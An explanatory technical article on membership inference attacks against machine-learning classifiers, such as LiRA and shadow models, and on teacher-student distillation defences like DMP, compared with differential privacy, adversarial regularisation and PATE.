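# Teacher-student training as a defence against membership inference

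## What is membership inference, and what are teacher and student models?

Membership inference means using a machine-learning model to try to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. The distinction matters when the training data is private, such as medical histories or shopping records. One defence is teacher-student training, in which the data's owner trains a teacher model on the data and keeps it secret, then releases a student model that has learned only from the teacher's answers.

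*Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that serves most of a small community. The hospital has trained a model on the past records of its diabetic patients to predict which patients will need readmission, and outsiders can query this model. An attacker who has part of the record of one resident, Alice, uses the model's answers to establish that her record was in the training data. Everyone in that data had diabetes, so Alice very likely has it too, even if the partial record did not include her diagnosis.

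Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace membership inference to genetics, where researchers showed that published statistics about a genomic dataset could reveal that one person's genome was in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, then applied the idea to classifiers. In one test, they took 67,330 real records of hospital stays in Texas and had a Google service train a model on 10,000 of them. The model predicted a patient's main procedure, out of the 100 most frequent, from details such as diagnosis, age and length of stay. The researchers could see only the model's answers, not its type or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Their attack still told members from non-members with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

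### Why members stand out

A classifier turns an input into a list of probabilities, one per class. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the training records. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A correct answer at 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, and one at 50% has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss directly on members, the records in the training set, and only indirectly on other records, through the general patterns the model learns. A model is overfitted if its loss is much lower on its training data than on fresh data from the same population.

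Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made the link exact. They defined the generalization error $R_{\text{gen}}$ as the expected loss on fresh records minus the expected loss on training records. They also defined an attacker's advantage as the share of members correctly identified minus the share of non-members wrongly accused. An attacker who answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss then has an advantage of exactly

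$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{gen}}}{B},$$

where $B$ is the largest loss possible. If the loss simply counts mistakes, $B$ is 1 and the advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. The Texas model was right on 66% of its training records and 51% of fresh ones, so this very crude attacker would have an advantage of 0.15, or an accuracy of 57.5%. The attack of Shokri and colleagues did considerably better, which means that the model's probabilities carried information about membership beyond whether its answer was right.

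Accuracy can hide most of a network's overfitting. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 99.9% on its training pictures and 93.6% on fresh ones, a modest gap, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the fresh pictures. The network classified most pictures of both kinds correctly, but its predictions were far more confident for the ones it had trained on.

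Overfitting is sufficient for membership inference, but Yeom and colleagues proved that it is not necessary. They constructed a training procedure that uses a secret key to plant extra responses in the model. The model performs almost normally on fresh data, but anyone with the key can tell who was in the training set. The construction is contrived, since the trainer has to collude with the attacker, but it shows that a small gap between training and test performance does not by itself prove that a model is safe from membership inference.

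The simplest practical attack queries the model on the record, computes the loss $\ell$, and answers "member" if $\ell$ is below a fixed threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran it against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. It was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its "member" answers should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its "non-member" answers were always right. The attack struggles to identify members because some records are easy. Any competent model gives a clear picture of a typical ship a low loss, whether or not it trained on that picture.

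### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

To correct for easy records, an attacker needs to know how a model would treat a record it had never trained on. The attacker can estimate this with shadow models, which the attacker trains by the same method as the target and on data from the same population, and so knows exactly which records went into each. Shokri and colleagues collected the outputs of their shadow models, labelled each one "in" or "out", and trained another classifier to tell the two apart. That classifier learned signs of membership common to all records of a class.

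LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, makes the comparison separately for each record. It runs as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the population, half of them with the record in question (the IN models) and half without it (the OUT models).
2. Query every shadow model on the record and convert the probability $p$ of the correct class into a score, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This conversion stretches the range between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. The scores then follow a bell curve fairly closely, which neither $p$ nor the loss does.
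3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN scores, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the OUT scores.
4. Query the target model on the record, compute its score $s$, and divide the two densities:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that the observed score is much more typical of models trained on the record. LiRA uses a ratio because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which establishes that among all tests that wrongly flag a given share of non-members, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio finds the most members. LiRA only approximates this ideal, because it reduces the whole target model to one score and assumes a bell curve.

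An example with invented numbers shows what the attack adds to a loss threshold. Suppose the target model gives the correct class of an unusual patient's record a probability of 0.95, so that $s = \log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. The IN models have a mean score of 3 on this record and the OUT models a mean of 0 (a probability of one half), both with a standard deviation of 1. The IN density at 2.94 is 0.398 and the OUT density is 0.0052, so $\Lambda$ is about 76. Suppose the target model is also 95% confident on a routine record, but the IN mean is 3.2 and the OUT mean is 3.0. Here $\Lambda$ is 0.97, which is almost no evidence either way. The loss is 0.05 in both cases, so a loss threshold could not distinguish the two records.

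The attack requires a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments, although the same models can be used to test every record if each record is in half of the training sets. An "offline" variant needs less computation. It trains only OUT models, before the attacker knows which records to test, and measures how unlikely the target's score would be for a non-member.

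### Measuring an attack

The oldest measure of an attack's success is its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. A more detailed measure uses the true positive rate, which is the share of members the attack identifies, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Loosening the attack's threshold raises the true positive rate but also the false positive rate. Plotting the two rates across all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the attack's performance in a single number, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack.

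Carlini and colleagues argue that accuracy and area under the curve are the wrong measures because both are averages. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same accuracy, but the first completely exposes one person in a thousand, while the second is useless in practice. The area under the curve is also misleading because more than half of it comes from thresholds at which the attack accuses over half of all non-members, which no attacker would use.

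They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their comparison of attacks on the same models shows how much the choice matters (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes):

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
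| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The three attacks have similar accuracy. However, the loss threshold identifies no training-set members under the stricter measure, even on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy is 78%. A defence tested only with a loss threshold, or only by accuracy, may therefore look much safer than it is. The stricter measure has since become the usual one, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects it to European data protection law, where the test is whether singling out a person is "reasonably likely".

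These figures depend on how the target was trained. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA identified 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate on their ordinary CIFAR-10 model. This fell to 2.7% when they added standard techniques against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a model already trained on a large public image collection. Neither change reduced test accuracy.

They also point out that members are usually rare among the people an attacker might ask about, which makes an accusation less reliable than one would expect from the two rates. In the invented example above, the ratio of 76 is strong evidence, but if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, it raises the probability of membership from 1% to just 43%. In their tests on the CIFAR-10 model with the techniques against overfitting, the attacker used a very strict threshold and had to set it from shadow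 models. On average, 91% of accusations were correct when a tenth of the candidates were members, and 67% when one in a hundred was.

Even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is measured over a whole population. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one chosen person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset of 50,000 records, the true positive rate of any attack on it can exceed the false positive rate by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. The defence would pass any test of this kind, although the chosen person has no privacy. Aerni and colleagues therefore measure attacks only on the most exposed records, using canaries (planted records) to stand in for them.

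### Differential privacy

Every measure so far describes how one particular attack did, and a better attack may come along. Differential privacy is a limit that holds for all attacks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

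$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is a factor of about 2.7. Delta is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, and is preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

To apply this to membership inference, let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" about Alice. The formula caps the attacker's true positive rate at $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, $\varepsilon = 1$ caps the true positive rate at about 0.27%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false positive rate. As Aerni and colleagues stress, these rates are measured over the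 randomness of training, with the dataset and the record held fixed, so the cap applies equally to the most unusual patient and the most ordinary one.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes the gradient (the change to the weights that would lower the loss) for each record separately, shrinks any gradient longer than a set length $C$, and averages the results. It then adds random noise in proportion to $C$. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that this noise masks the contribution of any single record. DP-SGD also tracks the total privacy loss across all steps.

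For many tasks, a strong privacy guarantee, with epsilon around 1, requires so much noise that the model becomes much less accurate. This loss of accuracy is the main reason researchers have looked for defences without a proof, including teacher-student training.

### Teachers, students and soft labels

Distillation is training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less compute to run. Their purpose was unrelated to privacy. The student learns from the teacher's soft labels. A soft label is the full list of class probabilities for an input, whereas a hard label is only the top class. Even the small probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalizes. In the paper's example,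 a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but this is still far more likely than its being mistaken for a carrot.

Often the small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

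A temperature of 1 leaves the model's usual probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. Take a teacher that gives a chest image the raw scores 6, 2 and 0 for three classes:

| Class | Raw score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| Bronchitis | 2 | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| Broken rib | 0 | 0.2% | 14.0% |

The order of the classes is the same, but at $T = 4$ the probabilities the teacher assigns to unlikely classes have a real influence on the student. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher's soft labels and runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

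Soft labels can transfer a surprising amount of what a teacher has learned. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they corrected one number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about 3s only from the teacher's answers about other digits.

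For privacy, the set-up involves two separate bodies of data. The teacher $f_T$ trains on the private dataset $D_T$. The owner then collects the teacher's soft labels on reference data $X_{\text{ref}}$, inputs that are not in $D_T$ and need no labels of their own. The student $f_S$ trains on the reference inputs paired with the teacher's soft labels, and never on $D_T$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, who proposed the defence DMP (distillation for membership privacy), give both models the same size, since compression is not the aim. Their student minimizes the average, over all reference inputs, of the Kullback-Leibler loss

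$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i \bar{y}_i \log\frac{\bar{y}_i}{f_S(x)_i},$$

where $\bar{y}_i$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$ and $f_S(x)_i$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. For the chest image at $T = 4$, a student that gave each class one third would have a loss of about 0.19.

The attacker has access to the student but never to the teacher. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs to the student and see its outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the student's weights. Researchers usually grant the attacker further knowledge, so that a defence does not look strong only because the attacker knew too little. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker knows the reference data, which is realistic if the data is public. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr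 keep the reference data private, but their attacker has the student's weights and already knows half of the members of $D_T$, the teacher's training data. In both cases, the attacker mainly tries to determine whether a given record was in $D_T$, even though the student was never trained on that dataset.

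## How can a student trained on reference data hide who was in the teacher's data?

A student that has never trained on a record cannot memorise it directly. It can reveal who was in the teacher's data only through the teacher's answers or through the owner's choice of inputs for the teacher to answer. DMP is the simplest defence based on this idea. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr released it in 2019 and published it at a conference in 2021, with an argument about which reference inputs reveal the least. In their experiments, the student was nearly as accurate as the teacher and much harder to attack.

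### The three phases of DMP

The owner first trains a teacher on the private data with no protection. In one of the original experiments, which used shopping records, the teacher classified all of its training records correctly but only 76% of new ones, so it was easy to attack. This is acceptable in DMP because outsiders have no access to the teacher, and training without constraints keeps its answers accurate.

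Next, the owner chooses the reference inputs and records the teacher's soft label for each one. Finally, the owner trains a student with the same architecture on these pairs alone, minimising the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ between the teacher's soft labels and the student's. The loss does not use true labels, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes on the reference inputs along with its correct answers. In the student's training, a member of $D_T$ differs from any other record only by whatever trace it left in the teacher's soft labels.

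The reference inputs must come from the same population as the private data, and in the original design they are not public. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr imagine an organisation such as a bank, which has many unlabelled customer records but few labelled ones because labelling is expensive. Later work often describes the reference data as public. Chourasia, Enkhtaivan and colleagues (2021), for example, write in *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* that DMP needs "a large amount of unlabeled public data". Keeping the reference data private makes it harder for an attacker to imitate the procedure, but the people in that data then need protection too.

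Chourasia and colleagues list three ways an owner can trade accuracy for privacy: raising the temperature of the teacher's soft labels, using fewer reference inputs, and leaving out inputs for which the teacher's predictions are uncertain. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a mathematical argument for leaving out those uncertain inputs.

### Why a confident answer should reveal less

The argument compares two possible training sets. The dataset $D$ includes a record $z$, say Alice's, and $D'$ is the same dataset without $z$. The reference inputs are the same in both cases. If both datasets were about equally likely to lead to the same student, an attacker could learn little about Alice by examining that student. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore want to keep the following quantity small, where $\theta_S$ stands for the student's weights:

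$$R = \left|\log \frac{\Pr(\theta_S \mid D, X_{\text{ref}})}{\Pr(\theta_S \mid D', X_{\text{ref}})}\right|$$

At $R = 0$, the two datasets are equally likely to produce this student. At $R = 1$, one is about 2.7 times as likely to produce it as the other.

Calculating $R$ requires a formula for the probability that training ends at particular weights. The formula comes from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, who assume that weights become exponentially less likely as their total training loss rises:

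$$\Pr(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ stands for the amount of randomness in training. Both papers write it as $T$, but it is a different quantity from the temperature that softens a teacher's answers. For the student, the training loss is the KL loss on the reference inputs. Substituting this loss and adding up the absolute changes gives

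$$R \le \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{ref}}} \Big|\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f_T^{-z}(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)\Big|,$$

where $f_T$ is the teacher trained on $D$ and $f_T^{-z}$ is the teacher trained on $D'$. The right-hand side is zero if the two teachers give the same answer to every reference input. The owner should therefore choose inputs on which the teacher's answer does not depend on any single private record.

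This conclusion is plausible, but the argument for it is not rigorous. It assumes that training produces weights according to the formula. Sablayrolles and colleagues match $\tau = 1$ to exact Bayesian sampling and a small $\tau$ to an averaged form of stochastic gradient descent, but an ordinary training run need not follow either. A small $\tau$ also makes the bound large, because $\tau$ is in the denominator. The argument also treats the teacher as fully determined by its data, although two training runs on the same data give different teachers.

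Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also leave out a normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one, even though it differs between $D$ and $D'$. In Sablayrolles and colleagues' derivation, this constant supplies the typical loss on a record among models that never trained on it. LiRA corrects for easy records in the same way. Restoring the constant would at most double the bound if the change in the total loss had the same limit for every possible student, but the published argument limits the change only for one particular student.

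To see which reference images give a better bound, suppose a teacher classifies chest images as pneumonia, bronchitis or broken rib, and the owner is considering two reference images, one clear and one ambiguous. The entropy of an answer, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how uncertain the answer is. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and for three classes it ranges from 0 for a certain answer to 1.10 for an even split.

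| Reference image | Answer with $z$ in the data | Answer without $z$ | Entropy of the answer with $z$ | Divergence between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.025, 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.020 |

If a student exactly reproduces the answers given without $z$, each image's term in the bound is the divergence in the last column divided by $\tau$. The ambiguous image therefore contributes about 13 times as much as the clear one.

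Removing $z$ changed the teacher's raw scores by similar amounts on the two images. On the clear image, it reduced pneumonia's lead over bronchitis by 0.23 and its lead over broken rib by 0.42. On the ambiguous image, it reduced both leads by 0.41. The probabilities changed less on the clear image because converting scores to probabilities compresses changes when one class is far ahead. An attacker with the teacher's exact answers could undo most of this compression by converting them to log-odds, as LiRA does. The score for pneumonia would then differ by 0.30 on the clear image and 0.41 on the ambiguous one. The protection therefore depends on the student not picking up such fine differences, which is plausible because the KL loss penalises it very little for missing them.

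The example also shows that the bound is useful for ranking inputs but almost useless as a guarantee. If 10,000 reference images were all as safe as the clear one, the bound at $\tau = 1$ would be about 15, so one dataset could be three million times as likely as the other to produce the student. A real record would probably affect most reference inputs far less. But the bound grows with every input the owner adds, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr never calculate it for an actual dataset.

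### From changed answers to low entropy

Computing the bound for every member would require retraining the teacher once per private record, or 10,000 times for a dataset the size of those in the Purchase experiments described below. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore use a series of approximations to replace the bound with a quantity that the owner can get from the existing teacher.

They begin by replacing the KL loss with the cross-entropy loss, assuming for now that the reference inputs have true labels. The aim is then to keep the teacher's loss on each reference input from changing much when the owner removes $z$. To check the substitution, they trained teachers with and without particular records and found that the change in loss was strongly correlated with the divergence between the teachers' answers. The match is not exact, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of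 the true class. If the true class is pneumonia and removing $z$ changes an answer from (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), the loss does not change, but the divergence between the answers is 0.007, more than four times the figure for the clear image.

The next approximation avoids retraining. Influence functions are a technique from statistics for estimating how a model would change without one of its training records. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. With $n$ training records, the estimated change in the loss on a reference input $x$ after removing $z$ is

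$$\mathcal{L}(x; \theta^{-z}) - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z; \theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which $z$ pulled on the weights. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, which determines how far the weights would move without that pull. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ converts this movement into a change in the loss on $x$.

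For a given $z$, the product $H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the same for every reference input, so the owner should look for inputs where $\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)$ is small. The gradient tends to be small where the loss is small, since the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the raw scores is the predicted probabilities minus the true label. Real reference inputs have no labels from which to compute the loss. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore use the entropy of the teacher's answer in its place, and arrive at the rule

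$$X_{\text{ref}}^{*} = \arg\min_{X_{\text{ref}}} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{ref}}} H\big(f_T(x)\big),$$

where $H$ now stands for entropy. In practice, the owner sorts the available inputs by the entropy of the teacher's answers and keeps the lowest.

The derivation of the influence estimate assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a model that has reached it. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression, which meets these conditions. They also tested a small neural network that did not, and the estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the true changes. That result may not hold for the network that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used for Purchase, which had 1.3 million weights compared with 2,616 in Koh and Liang's.

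Later tests found that the estimates get worse as networks grow. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, used a dataset small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the rank correlation between estimated and true changes from 0.82 to 0.56. On another small network, training without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. The quality of the estimates also varied considerably between test inputs, which is a drawback for a method that ranks inputs.

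Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes: training can end at many different sets of weights, practical estimates include a term that keeps the weights near their current values, and training usually stops before it has converged. They concluded that the estimates are instead a good approximation of how the model would change if one removed the record while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. This difference matters for DMP because its argument compares two teachers that the owner trained separately from the start.

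In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind influence estimates, and that even the result of exact retraining without one record depends heavily on chance. In their tests on small language models, the training examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study. The estimate is therefore informative about a typical record but cannot be relied on for any particular one.

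Substituting entropy for loss has its own weakness, because a confident answer can be wrong. If the teacher answers (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and the image shows a broken rib, the entropy is still 0.15 but the loss is 4.6. The derivation then gives no reason to expect a small gradient. Such an input may still be safe for a separate reason: confident answers are compressed whether or not they are correct.

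Near-copies of private records are a more serious problem. The entropy rule uses only the existing teacher's answer, and that teacher trained with $z$. Suppose a reference image is almost identical to Alice's, and the teacher answers (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) only because it memorised hers. Without her record, it would have answered (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The rule selects the image because the entropy is low, but the divergence between the two answers is 0.56 nats, 27 times the divergence for the ambiguous image. The influence estimate would not detect this either, because after memorisation the gradient on the near-copy is already close to zero.

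Shejwalkar and Houmansadr partly anticipate the problem. They observe that the teacher typically gives low-entropy answers on members, and their formal proposition requires reference inputs that are also far from the private data. Jagielski and colleagues describe the defence as relying on both distance and limited entropy. But the derivation doesn't use distance, and the final formula contains only entropy. Low entropy doesn't ensure distance either, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found no correlation between how close two inputs are and the entropy of the teacher's answers on them. An owner who follows the rule should therefore remove near-copies of the private data separately.

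The best support for the rule is an experiment by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who trained a teacher on 10,000 Purchase records and sorted the rest by the entropy of the teacher's answers. They then trained one student on the 10,000 lowest-entropy records, another on the next 10,000, and so on. Students trained on higher-entropy records were more accurate, but attacks on them also succeeded more often. Uncertain answers carry more information about both the teacher's members and how it generalises, so the rule gives up some accuracy for privacy.

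Even if every approximation held, the result would not be a worst-case guarantee. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr acknowledge that $R$ concerns one given private dataset, whereas differential privacy limits the corresponding ratio for every possible dataset and record. Some records can also influence the model far more than others. Koh and Liang showed for logistic regression that records with a high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate the model. The same reference inputs would then protect an unusual patient less than a typical one.

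DMP takes from Sablayrolles and colleagues a definition of membership privacy that is weaker than differential privacy. A trained model meets this definition for a record if, with high probability over the rest of the data, its loss on that record is at most slightly below the average loss of models that never trained on it. They call this a post-hoc guarantee because it concerns one finished model and one record. It is enough against an attacker who knows only the general population, but defending against one who already knows every other member requires differential privacy. The attacker in the DMP experiments knows half of the members, which is between these two cases.

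### The original experiments

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DMP on four datasets. Texas contains the hospital records that Shokri and colleagues used in their attack. Purchase records which of 600 products each of 197,324 shoppers bought, and the model sorts the shoppers into 100 shopping styles. For each of these two datasets, they used 10,000 private records and 10,000 reference records. For each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used 25,000 private pictures and 25,000 reference pictures. The picture collections were too small to select reference data from, so they used all the remaining pictures. Only the Purchase and Texas experiments therefore used the entropy rule.

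There were up to four attacks on each model. The simplest was the loss threshold. Another trained a classifier on the outputs of a shadow model, but the picture datasets had no data to spare for this. The two strongest trained a neural network on records whose membership the attacker already knew, including half of all members. The black-box version used the model's outputs and loss, and the white-box version added the gradients of the loss. Measured by the white-box attack, the results were as follows. (AlexNet and the two sizes of DenseNet are image-recognition networks. Adversarial regularisation is a rival defence.)

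| Dataset and network | Undefended: accuracy | Undefended: attack | DMP: accuracy | DMP: attack | Adversarial regularisation: accuracy | Adversarial regularisation: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Texas | 48.7% | 84.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% | 33.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 36.8% | 90.3% | 35.7% | 55.7% | 19.7% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100, small DenseNet | 65.2% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 26.5% | 51.4% |
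| CIFAR-100, large DenseNet | 65.5% | 82.3% | 65.3% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.5% | 77.9% | 65.0% | 51.3% | 53.4% | 51.9% |

DMP lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points compared with the undefended model. The attack's accuracy fell from 72–90% to 51–56% against the students. Access to the weights barely helped the attacker. On Purchase, the black-box attack reached 55.1% against the student and the white-box attack 55.3%.

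Some membership information still reached the student. The Purchase student classified 84.2% of the teacher's private records correctly, compared with 74.1% of fresh ones, although it had trained on neither. A ten-point gap between two random samples of the same population can only have come from the teacher, through its answers or through their role in selecting the reference inputs. The gap also accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. Yeom and colleagues' result implies that an attacker who calls every correctly classified record a member would be right 55.05% of the time. The white-box attack did only a quarter of a percentage point better.

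### Adversarial regularisation and ordinary regularisation

At the time, the main rival defence designed specifically against membership inference was adversarial regularisation. *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) trains a classifier and an attacking network in alternation. The attacking network learns to distinguish the classifier's outputs on members from its outputs on a separate set of records. The classifier then minimises its usual loss plus a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the attacking network's success. Unlike a DMP student, this classifier trains directly on the private data, so the penalty has to suppress memorisation while the usual loss encourages it.

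In the table above, DMP is much more accurate than adversarial regularisation at a similar level of attack success, with 63.1% against 26.5% on the small DenseNet. But adversarial regularisation did far better in its inventors' own tests. Nasr and colleagues reported 76.5% accuracy on Purchase, with an attack accuracy of 51.6%. They had 20,000 private records instead of 10,000, and their attack was weaker, reaching only 67.6% against an undefended model. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also chose a heavy penalty to match the privacy of DMP. When they tuned adversarial regularisation for the best balance, it reached 68.1% accuracy on Purchase, but attack accuracy rose to 62.3%.

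Independent work suggests that adversarial regularisation is a weak baseline. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) re-attacked Nasr and colleagues' defended models with simple rules, such as a separate confidence threshold for each class. Attack accuracy rose from the reported 51.6% to 59.5% on Purchase, and from 51.0% to 58.6% on Texas. They found that the defence did no better than early stopping, ending ordinary training before the model overfits.

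Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also compared DMP with standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On Purchase, models trained with these methods could match DMP's accuracy, but the white-box attack was right 70% to 77% of the time. Strengthening weight decay until the attack was no more accurate than against DMP reduced the model's accuracy to 42.5%. Later results from Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that other training recipes may do better.

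### DP-SGD and PATE

The comparison with DP-SGD used only CIFAR-10, because its accuracy on Texas and CIFAR-100 was too low to be useful. All the models in this table are AlexNets:

| Defence | Epsilon | Accuracy | White-box attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no guarantee | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| DMP | no guarantee | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| DP-SGD | 198.5 | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| DP-SGD | 50.2 | 36.9% | 50.2% |
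| DP-SGD | 12.5 | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| DP-SGD | 6.8 | 29.4% | 49.9% |

At about the same attack accuracy, DMP was 12.8 points more accurate than differential privacy with an epsilon of 198.5. That epsilon guarantees nothing of practical value, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{198.5}$, yet the attack did little better than guessing. Because the attack does not distinguish this setting from a much stronger guarantee, its near-failure against DMP is only weak evidence of privacy. The table does show that DMP is the much more accurate choice when the only goal is to resist this particular attack.

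PATE also trains a student on answers about reference data, but takes the answers from noisy votes among many teachers, which gives it a proof of differential privacy. For this comparison, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used a different network for both methods. A single teacher trained on all 25,000 private pictures had a test accuracy of 79.6%, and the DMP student reached 76.8%, with an attack accuracy of 50.8%. PATE has to divide the same pictures among its teachers:

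| Number of teachers | Pictures per teacher | Accuracy of the vote without noise | Best student accuracy | Epsilon for that student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 64.9% | 68.1% | 11,684 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 60.1% | 65.2% | 6,535 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 60.3% | 1,794 |

Even without noise, the teachers were much less accurate than a single teacher trained on all the data. Adding noise also reduced the number of labels, because PATE withholds an answer when the vote is not clear enough. With ten teachers and an epsilon of about 43, it labelled only 23 of the 25,000 reference pictures, and the resulting student was right 38.3% of the time.

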